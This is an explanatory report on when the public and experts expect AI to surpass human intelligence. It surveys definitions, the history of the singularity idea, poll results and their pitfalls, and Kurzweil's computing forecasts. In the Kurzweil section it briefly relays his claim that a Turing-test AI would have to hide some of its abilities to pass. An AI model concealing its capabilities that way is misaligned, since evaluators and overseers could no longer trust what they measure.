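# When the public expects AI to exceed human intelligence, and whether the question is too distant to matter

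## What is being dated: human-level AI, superintelligence and the singularity

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that builds machines to do things that people need intelligence to do, such as holding a conversation or proving a theorem. Since the middle of the twentieth century, mathematicians and science-fiction writers have suggested that such machines will one day surpass human intelligence, and several have predicted the year. Pollsters now ask the public to predict it too. Answers range from a few years to never, and many people consider the question too distant to matter.

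This disagreement is partly about what will happen and partly about definitions. Two people who expect the same machines in the same years can still name dates decades apart if one has in mind a machine that could hold down an ordinary office job and the other a machine that outthinks every living scientist. In this report, the crossover is the point at which AI exceeds human intelligence, and a person's timeline is their belief about when it will come. Dating the crossover requires stating what would count as exceeding human intelligence.

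### Three events under one name

In everyday talk, "AI overtaking us" can mean that AI matches people at most tasks, that it exceeds the best people, or that it begins to improve itself so fast that nobody can keep up. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) distinguished three levels of ability, using "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

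Most writers use different terms from Chalmers's. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually falls near the bottom of his ladder, is AI that can do most intellectual tasks about as well as people, though definitions vary a good deal. Superintelligence is at the top. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, by the computer scientist Toby Walsh (2017), quotes a typical definition from an earlier survey: "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including scientific creativity and social skills.

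The singularity is a process rather than a level of ability. In his later reply to his commentators, Chalmers describes it as a rapid rise to superintelligence in which each generation of intelligent systems creates a more intelligent one. Many people add that the future beyond that point becomes hard to predict. Chalmers divided the path to the singularity into three claims, because each could fail without the others. The first is that there will be AI at least equal to human intelligence, the second is that people or machines will soon extend it past the best humans, and the third is that the resulting system will soon lead to something far more intelligent. He allowed centuries for the first step, and by "soon" he meant within decades for each of the other two. He also allowed for exceptions, since a nuclear war or a deliberate decision to stop could prevent any of the steps. Someone who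 accepts the first claim but rejects the third expects AI that at least matches human intelligence, but no runaway increase after that.

All three claims assume that people and machines can be ranked on a single scale of intelligence. Chalmers acknowledged that this is open to question and assumed it for the sake of argument. The assumption matters for setting a date because a machine may be far better than people at one task and far worse at another, leaving no obvious moment when it reaches human level.

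The US government now also uses "superintelligence" in an official sense that is unrelated to exceeding human intelligence. *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order that President Trump signed on 29 September, requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" where they used to write "artificial intelligence". The law firm Arnold & Porter, in *What's In A Name?* (2026), explains that for now the new term covers exactly what the old one covers in existing law. According to Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*, that includes any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that humans have set, so a program that recommends films would seem to qualify. The term's appearance on a federal page is therefore no evidence that any machine has exceeded human intelligence. The president's science adviser has until late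 November 2026 to propose a new definition, which only Congress could put into law.

### One machine, opposite verdicts

An AI system might draft contracts, audit accounts, write software and do every other job that people do mainly at a screen better than nine in ten of the professionals in that job, and cost less than they do. If it still could not fix a leaking pipe, lay bricks or lift a patient out of bed, would AI have exceeded human intelligence?

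The imagined system has reached AGI by one careful recent definition. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts from AI specialists and from superforecasters, people with a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments. The organisers defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that occupation, at no more than five times the cost of the human labour. The pipe is irrelevant because the definition counts only non-physical tasks.

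By another definition, it falls well short. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier, Dafoe and colleagues (2017) asked machine-learning researchers about "high-level machine intelligence", which arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This covers every occupation, including physical ones such as plumbing. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace and colleagues, 2024) repeated the question, telling respondents to consider what is feasible, whether or not anyone has adopted it, and to exclude work for which being human is itself an advantage, such as jury service. Plumbing still counts under these instructions, so a machine without hands would not qualify.

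Müller and Bostrom coined the term "high-level machine intelligence" for a poll of experts, reported in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2014), because "AGI" and "singularity" would have tied their questionnaire to particular groups and opinions. They defined it as a machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. One expert complained that he or she could not say what a typical human is. Müller and Bostrom later wished they had explained "most", which could refer to most of the professions on a list or to the professions in which most people work. The desk-work system might meet the definition under only one of these readings. Later researchers kept the term but changed the definition. *High-level machine intelligence*, a chapter from a survey of 2,000 Americans, uses it to mean that machines can do almost all economically relevant tasks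 better than the median human at each task.

| Definition | Human standard | Work it covers | Does the desk-work system meet it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI, Longitudinal Expert AI Panel | 90th-percentile professional | Non-physical tasks only, with a cost limit | Yes |
| High-level machine intelligence, Müller and Bostrom | Typical human | Most professions | Depends on how one counts professions |
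| High-level machine intelligence, *High-level machine intelligence* | Median human at each task | Almost all economically relevant tasks | Probably not, since many of these are physical |
| High-level machine intelligence, Grace and colleagues | Human workers, on quality and cost | Every task, in any occupation | No |
| Superintelligence, quoted by Walsh | Best human brains | Practically every intellectual and social field | No, since one professional in ten still does better |

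The panel's report itself contains two definitions of AGI. A footnote describes the AGI question as asking about the first system to beat *top* human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. The imagined system beats nine in ten professionals but not the best of them, so it meets the definition in the main text but not the one in the footnote.

None of these verdicts is wrong. A government worried about office employment has reason to watch the first row of the table, and one planning for a world without human labour needs the fourth. But comparing dates across rows is misleading, because someone who says "2030" for the first and someone who says "2060" for the fourth may not disagree.

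### Where the idea came from

The mathematician Alan Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, began by rejecting the question of whether machines can think. Settling it by studying how people ordinarily use the words, he wrote, would mean taking a Gallup poll, which he thought absurd. He replaced the question with a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with two hidden players, a man and a woman, and tries to work out which is which. A machine then takes the place of one of them, and the test is whether the interrogator goes wrong as often as before. Turing noted that this set-up draws a fairly sharp line between people's physical and intellectual capacities, so a machine that cannot lay bricks could still pass.

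He also believed that in about fifty years computers would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes of questions. He was predicting that machines would imitate people, which falls well short of surpassing them. Near the end of the paper he hoped that machines would "eventually compete with men in all purely intellectual fields", but he gave no date for that.

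The statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, added the idea of runaway improvement. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine than people can, and that machine could design a better one still, leading to what Good called an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century, and he opened the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building one early.

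The term "singularity" came into use later. The mathematician John von Neumann had spoken in the 1950s of ever-accelerating technology approaching "some essential singularity" in history, and the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge took up the word in a 1983 opinion article. Vinge's better-known statement is *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a talk for a symposium co-sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center. He argued that von Neumann had still been thinking of normal progress, whereas the essential thing was the creation of minds greater than human. He added that once such minds drive events, "our models must be discarded", and people can no more picture what comes next than an animal can picture human affairs. His routes to that point included AI, computer networks that "wake up", close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain. He suspected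 that amplifying human intelligence would prove easier than building an artificial mind from nothing.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized the idea of the singularity in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He emphasized the acceleration of technology as a whole and expected human-level AI by 2030. According to Chalmers, that date is based on estimates of when engineers will be able to emulate an entire human brain.

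So the word reached the public with several meanings already inside it. Chalmers sorts them by strength. In the loosest sense a singularity is any ever-faster technological change with unpredictable results, which is nearest to Kurzweil. The core sense is Good's explosion. In the strictest sense speed and intelligence go to infinity, and the reasoning behind that one is a short sum. Suppose that machines as able as people need two years of work to double the speed of computers, and that they themselves run on the faster computers afterwards. The next doubling takes them one year, the one after that six months, then three:

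2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

After four years the number of doublings would be infinite. As Chalmers says, physics rules that out, but he thinks speed and intelligence could go far beyond the human range before reaching a limit. The objection that nothing grows to infinity therefore refutes only the version of the singularity that requires infinite growth.

### How people state a date

People most often give a timeline as a single year, which leaves out most of what a listener needs to know. "2040" may be the year by which the speaker thinks the crossover more likely than not, the earliest year they can imagine it, or the year by which they would be astonished if it hadn't happened. Good avoided this ambiguity by writing "more probable than not", which amounts to a probability above 50% by the end of 2000. Vinge gave a range, saying he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after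 2030. A critic had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been promising such things for thirty years, and Vinge wanted to avoid a date that would keep shifting as time passed.

Survey researchers mostly ask for the probability of an event by a given year. Respondents to the American survey estimated the chance of high-level machine intelligence within 10, 20 and 50 years. The 2024 study by Grace and colleagues reports a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. Both figures come from the same forecast, so a newspaper could accurately report either one.

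The median year in one person's forecast is the year by which they think the event is 50% likely to have happened. The other 50% covers both its happening later and its never happening. For a group, "median" often means the middle answer, with half the respondents below it and half above. Grace and colleagues instead fitted a smooth curve to each respondent's answers, averaged the curves, and took the year at which the average reaches 50%. These methods can give different years from the same replies.

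Some questionnaires offer only broad time bands. The survey from which Walsh took his definition of superintelligence allowed four answers: within 10 years, in 10 to 25 years, in more than 25 years, and never. Someone who expects superintelligence in 30 years and someone who expects it in 500 would both choose "more than 25 years". One merit of the format is that it includes "never".

That answer easily gets lost. Take an invented respondent, Nadia, who thinks there is an 80% chance that AI will ever do every job better than people. Asked for the year if it does happen, she gives a median of 2040. This is a conditional forecast, a date that assumes the event occurs and so leaves out the 20% of her belief that says it won't. Her actual probability for 2040 is

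0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4

or 40%. To find the year at which she reaches 50% overall, divide 0.5 by 0.8, which gives 62.5%; her median, with "never" counted in, is the year by which her conditional forecast has climbed that high. If she puts the conditional chance at 75% by 2060, and it rises evenly in between, that year is 2050. Ten years have appeared from nowhere except the phrasing. And had Nadia given only 40% to "ever", she could still say "2040, if it happens", but her overall probability would never get to 50% and she would have no median year at all.

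Real forecasts come in this form. The median expert on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel will agree that AGI exists. Assuming that they do, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Nadia's arithmetic turns these into overall chances of about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. These figures are approximate because they combine medians from a group, not one person's beliefs. The organisers' own heading omits the condition and gives "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050".

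### When, and whether the date matters

A predicted date for AI does not settle how much attention the subject deserves. Chalmers wrote in 2010 that he would be surprised by human-level AI within three decades, and put its chance before 2100 at somewhat over one-half. He still thought the subject was of enormous practical concern, because he held that even a small chance of a singularity is reason to consider what forms it might take and whether people can influence the outcome. Someone else might expect AI to surpass human intelligence in ten years and be unconcerned, because they think the machines will be harmless or that nothing they do now could make a difference.

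When AI will exceed human intelligence, under a stated definition, is a separate question from whether the matter deserves attention now. Forecasts and measurements of progress bear directly on the first question. The second depends partly on the date, but also on how much is at stake, what else needs the same effort, and the lead time, which is how long it takes to prepare through research, laws or institutions. If preparation takes thirty years and AI will exceed human intelligence in forty, preparation has to begin within ten years to be finished in time.

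## What surveys find about when the public expects it

Across seven survey projects, most of them American, the public's estimates of when human-level AI will arrive range from two years away to never. The projects differed in how they worded the event, which answers they offered, and how sceptics were treated in calculating an average. These differences explain much, but not all, of the disagreement.

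The two oldest surveys are Walsh's, which compared experts with readers of a news article about AI, and the 2018 survey of 2,000 Americans behind *High-level machine intelligence*. The polling company Public First asked Americans the question twice, and both reports are titled *What does the public think about AI?* (Dupont, Wride and colleagues, 2023; Dupont, Ali and colleagues, 2024). The Sentience Institute, a research group, runs a repeated American survey on AI, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS), and *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports its forecasts from 2023.

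Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza invited a random sample of 4,046 adults in Sweden to take the survey reported in *When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025), and about a quarter replied. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to reduce extreme risks from technology, summarises a poll by the firm Bryson Gillette in *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). The full results are in Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel includes a sample of the public alongside its experts and superforecasters.

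| Survey | Date and sample | What people were dating | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walsh | Published in a journal in 2018; readers of a news article about AI | High-level machine intelligence, at 50% probability | Median 2039 |
| *High-level machine intelligence* | 2018; 2,000 US adults | Chance of high-level machine intelligence within 10, 20 and 50 years | Median 54% by 2028, 70% by 2038, 88% by 2068; pooled 50% date 2026 |
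| Dupont and colleagues, first poll | March 2023; 2,052 US adults | An AI as smart as a human | Median in the 2030s according to the main text, 2023–2029 according to the summary |
| Anthis and colleagues | May–July 2023; 1,099 US adults | "If you had to guess, how many years from now" until AGI, human-level AI and superintelligence | Medians of 2, 5 and 5 years, leaving out "never" |
| Dupont and colleagues, second poll | Published May 2024; US adults | When an AI is "likely to be first developed that is as smart as a human" | 55% by the end of the 2030s; 28% say it has already happened |
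| Fors Connolly and colleagues | June–October 2024; 1,026 Swedish adults | Whether, and then when, AI "could perform all types of jobs as well as humans" | 71.6% never; 13.1% within ten years |
| Future of Life Institute | September–October 2025; 2,000 US adults | "When do you think the following will be developed?", for expert-level and superhuman AI | 49% expect expert-level AI within 2 years; 49% expect superhuman AI within 5 |
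| Longitudinal Expert AI Panel | April–May 2026; the panel's public sample | AI that succeeds at 80% of software tasks that take an expert eight hours or more | Median 2037 |

### Counting "never" and "already"

Fors Connolly and colleagues asked people in Sweden whether AI will lead to computers or robots that can do every type of job as well as people. Of the 938 who answered, 71.6% said it will not happen, so the median answer for the whole group is "never". Only those who said yes then chose a time band, so the results depend heavily on whether the people who said no are counted.

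Now leave those people out. Some 0.7% of respondents expected such machines in less than a year, 4.1% in one to five years and 8.3% in six to ten, which makes 13.1% within ten years. Those who expect the machines at any time come to 28.4%. Both percentages have the same base, so one can be divided by the other:

13.1 ÷ 28.4 ≈ 0.46

Nearly half of the Swedes who expect machines to do every job expect this within ten years, and the median answer in this group is 11 to 15 years. (The paper's text puts the ten-year figure at 12% of all respondents, apparently because it omits the 0.7% in the shortest band. That would lower the group's share to 42%.) The group has only about 266 people, so its share could easily be off by six points in either direction. A newspaper could report the same answers as "Swedes say never" or as "Swedes expect it in 11 to 15 years". According to the paper's abstract,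 the public places AGI more than 20 years away, but only 5.4% of respondents chose that band.

AIMS followed the second method. Its medians of two and five years leave out everyone who answered "never", which makes them conditional forecasts like Nadia's. The AIMS figures for sentient AI, meaning AI that can have good and bad experiences, suggest that this omission explains little of why the dates are so short. In the main 2023 wave, 10% said that AI will never be sentient. Including them moves the median only from the 45th percentile of the whole sample to the 50th. It is unclear why so few Americans chose "never".

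People's answers depend partly on how the question is worded. Asking "If you had to guess, how many years from now" presupposes that the event will happen. The Swedish questionnaire first asked respondents to choose between "will" and "will not", so someone who thinks the event is 40% likely has to pick "will not", even if they have a rough date in mind.

That cannot be the whole explanation, because Americans in the 2018 survey could also have expressed scepticism, by putting the chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2068 at zero. Yet three-quarters put it at 70% or more, and anyone that confident would have answered "will" to the Swedish question. The countries differ, six years passed between the surveys, and "all types of jobs" sets a higher bar than "almost all" economically relevant tasks. The surveys don't show how much each of these differences contributed.

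People who answer "already" make the public's forecast earlier, the opposite effect of those who answer "never". In the 2024 Public First poll, 28% of Americans said that an AI as smart as a human already exists, and 55% expected one by the end of the 2030s. If the 55% includes the 28%, as the wording suggests, then about half of that group were giving an opinion about the present, and only 27% of Americans expected such an AI to arrive between 2024 and 2039. That is fewer than four in ten of the 72% who did not answer "already".

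People who answer "already" may have a particular ability in mind, and those who disagree may be thinking of a different one. For *Do Americans think AI is smarter than Donald Trump?* (2026), YouGov asked 1,110 Americans in July 2026 to compare AI with humans at answering three kinds of question. On questions that need factual knowledge, 44% thought AI was better and 18% thought it was worse. The split was closer on complex reasoning, at 33% to 28%, and on creativity more people thought AI was worse (37%) than better (25%).

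How a pollster handles "don't know" answers also affects the results. The summary of the 2023 Public First report gives an average expected date between 2023 and 2029 and says 28% think human-level AI already exists. The body of the report gives a median in the 2030s and puts that share at 21%. Dupont and colleagues don't explain the difference. The higher percentage may leave out people with no opinion, as the report appears to do for its question on human extinction, where 19% in the summary becomes 26% "of those who expressed an opinion".

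### What people had in mind

The AIMS researchers showed their respondents definitions of "robots/AIs" and "large language models", but not of AGI, human-level AI or superintelligence. They left those terms undefined to keep the questionnaire light, and because they regarded people's own readings of a term as part of the public opinion they were measuring. The median American put AGI two years away but both human-level AI and superintelligence five years away, even though most specialists treat AGI and human-level AI as much the same thing. The simplest explanation for the gap is that many respondents did not know what "AGI" stood for and guessed.

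Later AIMS waves have not replaced those medians. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) describes the series as a whole as showing that Americans expect these systems within two to five years, but its new results, from late 2024, concern other questions. *2025 End of Year Summary* (Pauketat, 2026) reports that the Institute ran another wave and a supplement in 2025, but gives no expected dates from either.

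Respondents had to set their own standard for Public First's phrase "as smart as a human", and the company asked them what it was. In 2023, 47% said an AI would have to be able to hold a conversation with a human, 43% that it would have to be creative, and 40% that it would have to discover a new scientific idea. Another 12% said an AI could never be as smart as a human. In 2024, more than 40% thought it would have to feel emotions. Someone who requires only conversation could reasonably have answered "already" in 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT, while someone who requires emotions might never think an AI qualifies.

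One might expect a fuller description to push dates back, by making clear how demanding the event is. The Future of Life Institute's poll does not bear this out. Its respondents read that expert-level AI could carry out a scientific research project from start to finish, run a business plan over several years and teach university courses, all without human guidance. Even so, 49% expected it within two years. (The Institute calls this a majority, which it narrowly isn't, and its wording leaves open whether the 49% includes people who answered "already exists".)

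Besides defining the event, the description told respondents that Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta are working on expert-level AI. The text on superhuman AI added that many researchers think it could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks. Statements like these may lead people to give earlier dates, although Bryson Gillette reports that few respondents expected expert-level AI to lead quickly to superhuman AI.

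The Swedish phrase "all types of jobs" discourages early dates because a single exception is enough for a "no". Someone who can picture a machine doing the work of an accountant, a driver and a surgeon, but not of a midwife, has to say that it will not happen. In the 2023 Public First poll, which asked about people's own jobs, 45% of American workers believed that an AI could do their job better than they could within ten years, while 13% of Swedes expected AI to match people at every job in that time. The two samples differ in more than the question, but wording affects experts' answers in the same way. Fors Connolly and colleagues point out that AI researchers gave a 50% chance of automating all tasks by 2047, but of automating all occupations only by 2116, and they suspect that their own wording made Swedes more sceptical.

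### Agreeing with opposite statements

Yahoo/YouGov (2025) interviewed 1,770 American adults between 23 and 27 October 2025, with a margin of error of 3.1 points. Android Central's *AI can do a lot of things, but is 'kill all humans'* relays what they said about the future of AI. Asked how likely it is that AI will keep improving but never surpass human intelligence, 61% said somewhat or very likely. Asked the same about AI being able to do any intellectual task a human can, 64% said somewhat or very likely. If everyone answered both questions, the overlap must be at least

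61 + 64 − 100 = 25

so at least a quarter of American adults agreed with both.

Those statements are logically compatible. A machine could equal people at every intellectual task and surpass them at none, although one that also worked day and night would arguably be more than their equal. A person who thinks the chances are even might also call both an outcome and its opposite "somewhat likely". The first result is harder to reconcile with a third, that 63% thought it likely that AI will become so intellectually advanced that humans cannot control it. *Android Central* lists five statements, including that AI will help cure cancer and that it will destroy humanity, and majorities of 53% to 64% agreed with each. Because the rates are so similar for such different futures, some respondents were probably agreeing with whatever statement they were given.

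AIMS contains a clearer example, because the same people answered two questions about the same event. When Anthis and colleagues asked whether AI could ever be sentient, 38.2% said yes, 38.0% were not sure and 23.8% said no. When they asked how many years it would take, without a "not sure" option, only 10% answered "never". The other 90% either gave a number or said that AI is already sentient. At least half of the sample (90% minus 38.2%) therefore gave a date for something they had not said was possible, and at least one person in eight had said it was impossible. The researchers caution against comparing the two questions directly because only one offered "not sure", but this difference makes the comparison useful for showing that a large share of people who are unsure whether something can happen will still give a year for it when they cannot choose "not sure".

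The share of people who said AI is already sentient varied much less between questions. It was 20.0% on the question about years and 18.8% on a direct question about the present that allowed "not sure". People seem to be more consistent about what they think AI is today than about whether and when it will change.

The answer format affects more than dates. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, has found that the public's estimates of the risk from AI also change enormously depending on how people have to answer.

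Sweden has a milder version of the same puzzle. More Swedes expected superintelligent machines beyond human control (33.9%) than expected machines able to do every job as well as people (28.4%). Some may have imagined a machine that can outwit governments but can't do some manual jobs, which is a coherent belief. Films may also have made the first idea familiar, while the second may sound like a claim that needs checking.

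### From earlier than the experts to later

In the older surveys, the public expected AI to catch up with humans much sooner than experts did. *High-level machine intelligence* pooled its 2,000 answers by the method that Grace and colleagues had used for experts. The public's pooled forecast reached a 50% chance in 2026, compared with 2061 for the experts. In Walsh's survey, the median answer was 2039 among readers of the news article and 2061 among AI experts.

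By 2026, the order had reversed on at least one question. Using a measure from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel asked when a model will succeed at 80% of software tasks that take an expert eight hours or more. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030, and the median member of the public 2037.

Some evidence suggests that experts' expectations have shifted while the public's have barely changed. Experts' dates for high-level machine intelligence moved earlier between the 2016 and 2023 surveys. Within the panel, the public's expectations about AI's impact have also changed least. The organisers asked people to place AI in 2040 on a ten-level scale of technological importance, and asked again about nine months later. The average rose by 0.39 of a level among superforecasters, 0.20 among experts and 0.07 among the public.

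However, the public has not become cautious about dates in general. Half a year before the panel's survey, 49% of the Future of Life Institute's respondents expected expert-level AI within two years, and the description they had read included writing sophisticated software to run critical infrastructure. AI that can do that could easily handle a day's programming, so about half of one public sample expected by late 2027 an ability that the median respondent in another public sample expected in 2037. Public opinion is unlikely to have changed that much in six months. The wording of the questions is a better explanation, because "expert-level AI" evokes a general impression of rapid progress in a way that "eight-hour software tasks at 80% success" does not.

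The panel's other answers suggest that members of the public had no particular rate of progress in mind. The longest 80% time horizon stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened in April 2026. Asked where it would be at the end of the year, the public's median answer was 3 hours, close to the experts' 3.4 and the superforecasters' 3.5. That is one doubling in eight months. Getting from 3 hours to 8 takes

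log₂(8 ÷ 3) ≈ 1.4

further doublings, and the public's median date allows more than ten years for them. The experts' answers also imply a slowdown, but a much smaller one. Medians from two separate questions need not describe any one person, and someone could have a reason to expect progress to stall in 2027. It seems more likely that many people gave a small number to a question about this year and a distant date to a question about a target that sounded difficult.

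The gap in 2018 may also be partly due to wording, since the experts were given a stricter definition of high-level machine intelligence (every task, not almost all). *High-level machine intelligence* argues that this cannot explain the gap, for two reasons. The first is that the difference in dates was too large, which is plausible. The second is that a pilot survey in July 2017 produced similar results with the experts' definition. But the pilot's definition, as quoted there, describes computers that operate "with the intelligence of an average human being", which is a far lower bar than the experts' definition. The pilot respondents gave that event a 44% chance by 2027, and they were not asked about the harder one.

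The surveys therefore don't establish that the public became more cautious than the experts between 2018 and 2026. Showing that would require asking both groups the same question in both years. The panel asked about AGI, but its published highlights give a forecast year only for experts and superforecasters.

### Education and knowledge

People who know more about AI don't agree on a date, so there is less reason to give their answers more weight. In the 2018 survey, 195 of the 2,000 Americans had a degree in computer science or engineering. Their median estimate of the chance of high-level machine intelligence was 50% by 2028 and 70% by 2038, nearly the same as everyone else's. By 2068, their estimate was 73%, compared with 88% for the rest. The graduates seem to have doubted more often that it would happen at all, but not to have expected it much later if it did.

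The American poll of 2025 points the other way. Bryson Gillette tested respondents on 16 things that AI can or cannot do now and grouped them by score. Among high scorers, 86% thought companies or governments will develop expert-level AI, compared with 59% of low scorers. For superhuman AI, the figures were 77% and 54%. These answers concern whether such AI will be developed, not when. The test itself may also explain part of the gap. Several of its correct answers say that AI has an ability, such as deceiving people, so anyone inclined to think AI is capable will get those right and also expect more of it in the future.

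The same poll shows a different pattern when people rate their own knowledge. The share expecting superhuman AI was 57% among people who said they had no knowledge of AI, 70% among those who claimed basic or working knowledge, and 59% among those who called themselves advanced or expert. In this last group, 36% thought something would prevent it. They may know of obstacles that others have missed, or they may overrate their knowledge. Bryson Gillette found that people who claim experience with AI often hold views like those of the low scorers.

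Among respondents in Sweden who expected a given development, neither education nor sex correlated significantly with when they expected it. People who rated their knowledge of AI more highly expected uncontrollable superintelligence slightly later (a correlation of 0.14, on a scale from −1 to 1), and older people expected it slightly sooner (−0.19). Neither age nor self-rated knowledge made a measurable difference to when people expected machines that do every job.

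Respondents' familiarity with AI also depends on where researchers recruit them. In late 2024, Pauketat and colleagues ran the AIMS questionnaire on two American samples, one from panels balanced to match the census and one from Prolific, a website where people sign up to take part in studies. In the Prolific sample, 64% had held a conversation with an AI, against 29% in the census-matched sample. Fewer Prolific respondents thought that sentient AI already exists (11% against 17%), but more thought it possible (41% against 35%). The two samples differed significantly on 82% of the questions, and differences remained after adjusting for age, income, politics and experience with AI. A poll of online volunteers can therefore misrepresent the public even when its mix of ages and sexes is right.

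### Whether people hold these dates as beliefs

A respondent who answers "2035" may have believed it for years or may have just thought of it. Only about half of Bryson Gillette's respondents had given the long-term effects of AI much thought before the interview. Many of the others were probably being asked about timing for the first time, and a date made up on the spot is unlikely to guide how they vote, save or choose a career.

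Swedes gave sharply different answers about different AI developments, even though the questions and time bands were the same. About 83% expected AI to bring major medical breakthroughs, 57% within ten years, while 28% expected machines that do every job, 13% within ten years. People who ticked boxes at random, or who say "never" to anything about AI, would not produce that contrast. Most Swedes find medical breakthroughs much more believable than machines that do every job, even if one doubts the particular years they chose.

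In 2023, Public First found that 56% of Americans expected human-level AI by the end of the 2030s. In 2024 the figure was 55%, even though 51% said that AI was developing faster than they had expected, a clear rise on the year before. People may hold a steady view that a year of surprising news doesn't change. Or "the 2030s" may be what comes to mind when someone asks about a technology that feels close but has not arrived, in which case the same poll will find Americans saying "the 2040s" in ten years' time. Asking the same people twice, some months apart, would help to distinguish these explanations, but Public First drew a new sample each time, and AIMS excludes anyone who has taken part before.

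## The view that AI will pass human intelligence soon

Some people have argued at length for an early date, whereas a survey respondent who gives one may be guessing. Kurzweil has defended 2029 since the 1990s, based on the falling price of computing. In 2025 a group of forecasters argued that AI would soon do the research that improves AI, and that it could surpass human intelligence within about a year of that. The heads of several AI companies have given dates just as early.

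### Computing power and the brain

Kurzweil argued in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) that people misjudge the future because they expect change to continue at its recent pace. Technology improves exponentially, so the early doublings go almost unnoticed. In the 1980s the internet grew from 20,000 to 80,000 nodes in two years, and the public did not notice. A decade later it quadrupled again, from 20 million to 80 million, and people noticed.

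Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns is the claim that each generation of a technology supplies better tools for making the next, so progress speeds up. He argues that each technique eventually levels off and engineers turn to another, as they did when transistors replaced vacuum tubes. He plotted 49 twentieth-century machines and found that the computing speed $1,000 would buy doubled every three years until 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by the time he was writing. He expected transistors to stop shrinking by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to take over.

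He then estimated how much computing a brain does:

100 billion neurons × 1,000 connections each × 200 calculations per second = 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second

On his trend, $1,000 would buy that much computing in about 2023. The estimate of the brain's computing power is crude, but even if the brain does a hundred times more, computers would need fewer than seven extra doublings to catch up. At one doubling a year, that would delay the date by less than seven years.

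Kurzweil calls fast enough hardware "necessary but not sufficient", because a computer also needs the right software. He expected engineers to find that software mainly by scanning brains and copying their methods. In *The Singularity Is Near*, he forecast working models of the whole brain by the mid-2020s, and human-level hardware and software by the end of that decade. He expected machines to pass people soon after, because they are faster, remember perfectly and can copy a skill to one another in seconds, whereas each person has to learn a skill such as speaking French.

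The software half of this argument is the weaker one. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, which reconstructs the book's reasoning, notes that Kurzweil describes understanding of the brain as growing exponentially but never estimates when it will be sufficient. Today's chatbots were also built by training on text rather than by scanning brains. Kurzweil partly allowed for this in 2001, when he predicted that computers would be reading for themselves by the 2010s.

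The date of 2045 comes from a separate calculation. As AI Impacts sets it out, $1,000 buys 10¹⁷ calculations per second in the early 2030s, and the world spends $10¹² a year on computing. Each year's new machines therefore add

(10¹² ÷ 10³) × 10¹⁷ = 10²⁶

calculations per second, about as many as all living human brains perform together. By the mid-2040s $1,000 buys 10²⁶ on its own, and a year's new machines exceed all those brains a billion times over. Kurzweil puts the singularity there. AI Impacts finds it unclear why the events of the early 2030s would not already be disruptive enough to count.

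The calculation also requires growth to speed up. For $1,000 to buy a billion times more computing power within about fifteen years, the amount has to double thirty times, or once every six months. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil puts the current rate at one doubling about every sixteen months, slower than the yearly doubling he reported in 2005. At the current rate, thirty doublings take forty years, which moves the singularity, as he defined it in 2005, to the 2070s. AI Impacts also gives a more generous figure for the early 2030s, which would require only about twenty doublings and put the date around 2060.

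Kurzweil nevertheless wrote in 2024 that progress had "kept on schedule", and he kept both his dates, 2029 and 2045, though their meaning has shifted a little. The later book describes 2045 as the time when people merge with AI, through links between the brain and remote computers that multiply human intelligence millions of times. The 2029 date is for an AI that passes a demanding version of Turing's test, under rules Kurzweil agreed for a bet with Mitch Kapor. He adds that such an AI would have to hide some of its abilities, since solving any mathematical problem instantly would give it away, and he concludes that it would by then be far beyond the best humans in most fields. That doesn't follow, because a machine can far exceed people at one task, as a pocket calculator does at arithmetic, without exceeding them in most fields.

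Kurzweil's estimate of the brain's computing speed has also become unclear. In Science Friday's *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024), a radio interview, he said he had estimated about a trillion calculations per second, which is 10,000 times lower than his 2005 estimate. At the price he quoted in the same interview, that much computing already cost less than ten dollars. He may have meant a trillion calculations per second per dollar. If he did mean a trillion in total, the hardware has been cheap enough for years, and his date of 2029 depends entirely on the software.

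### AI that does AI research

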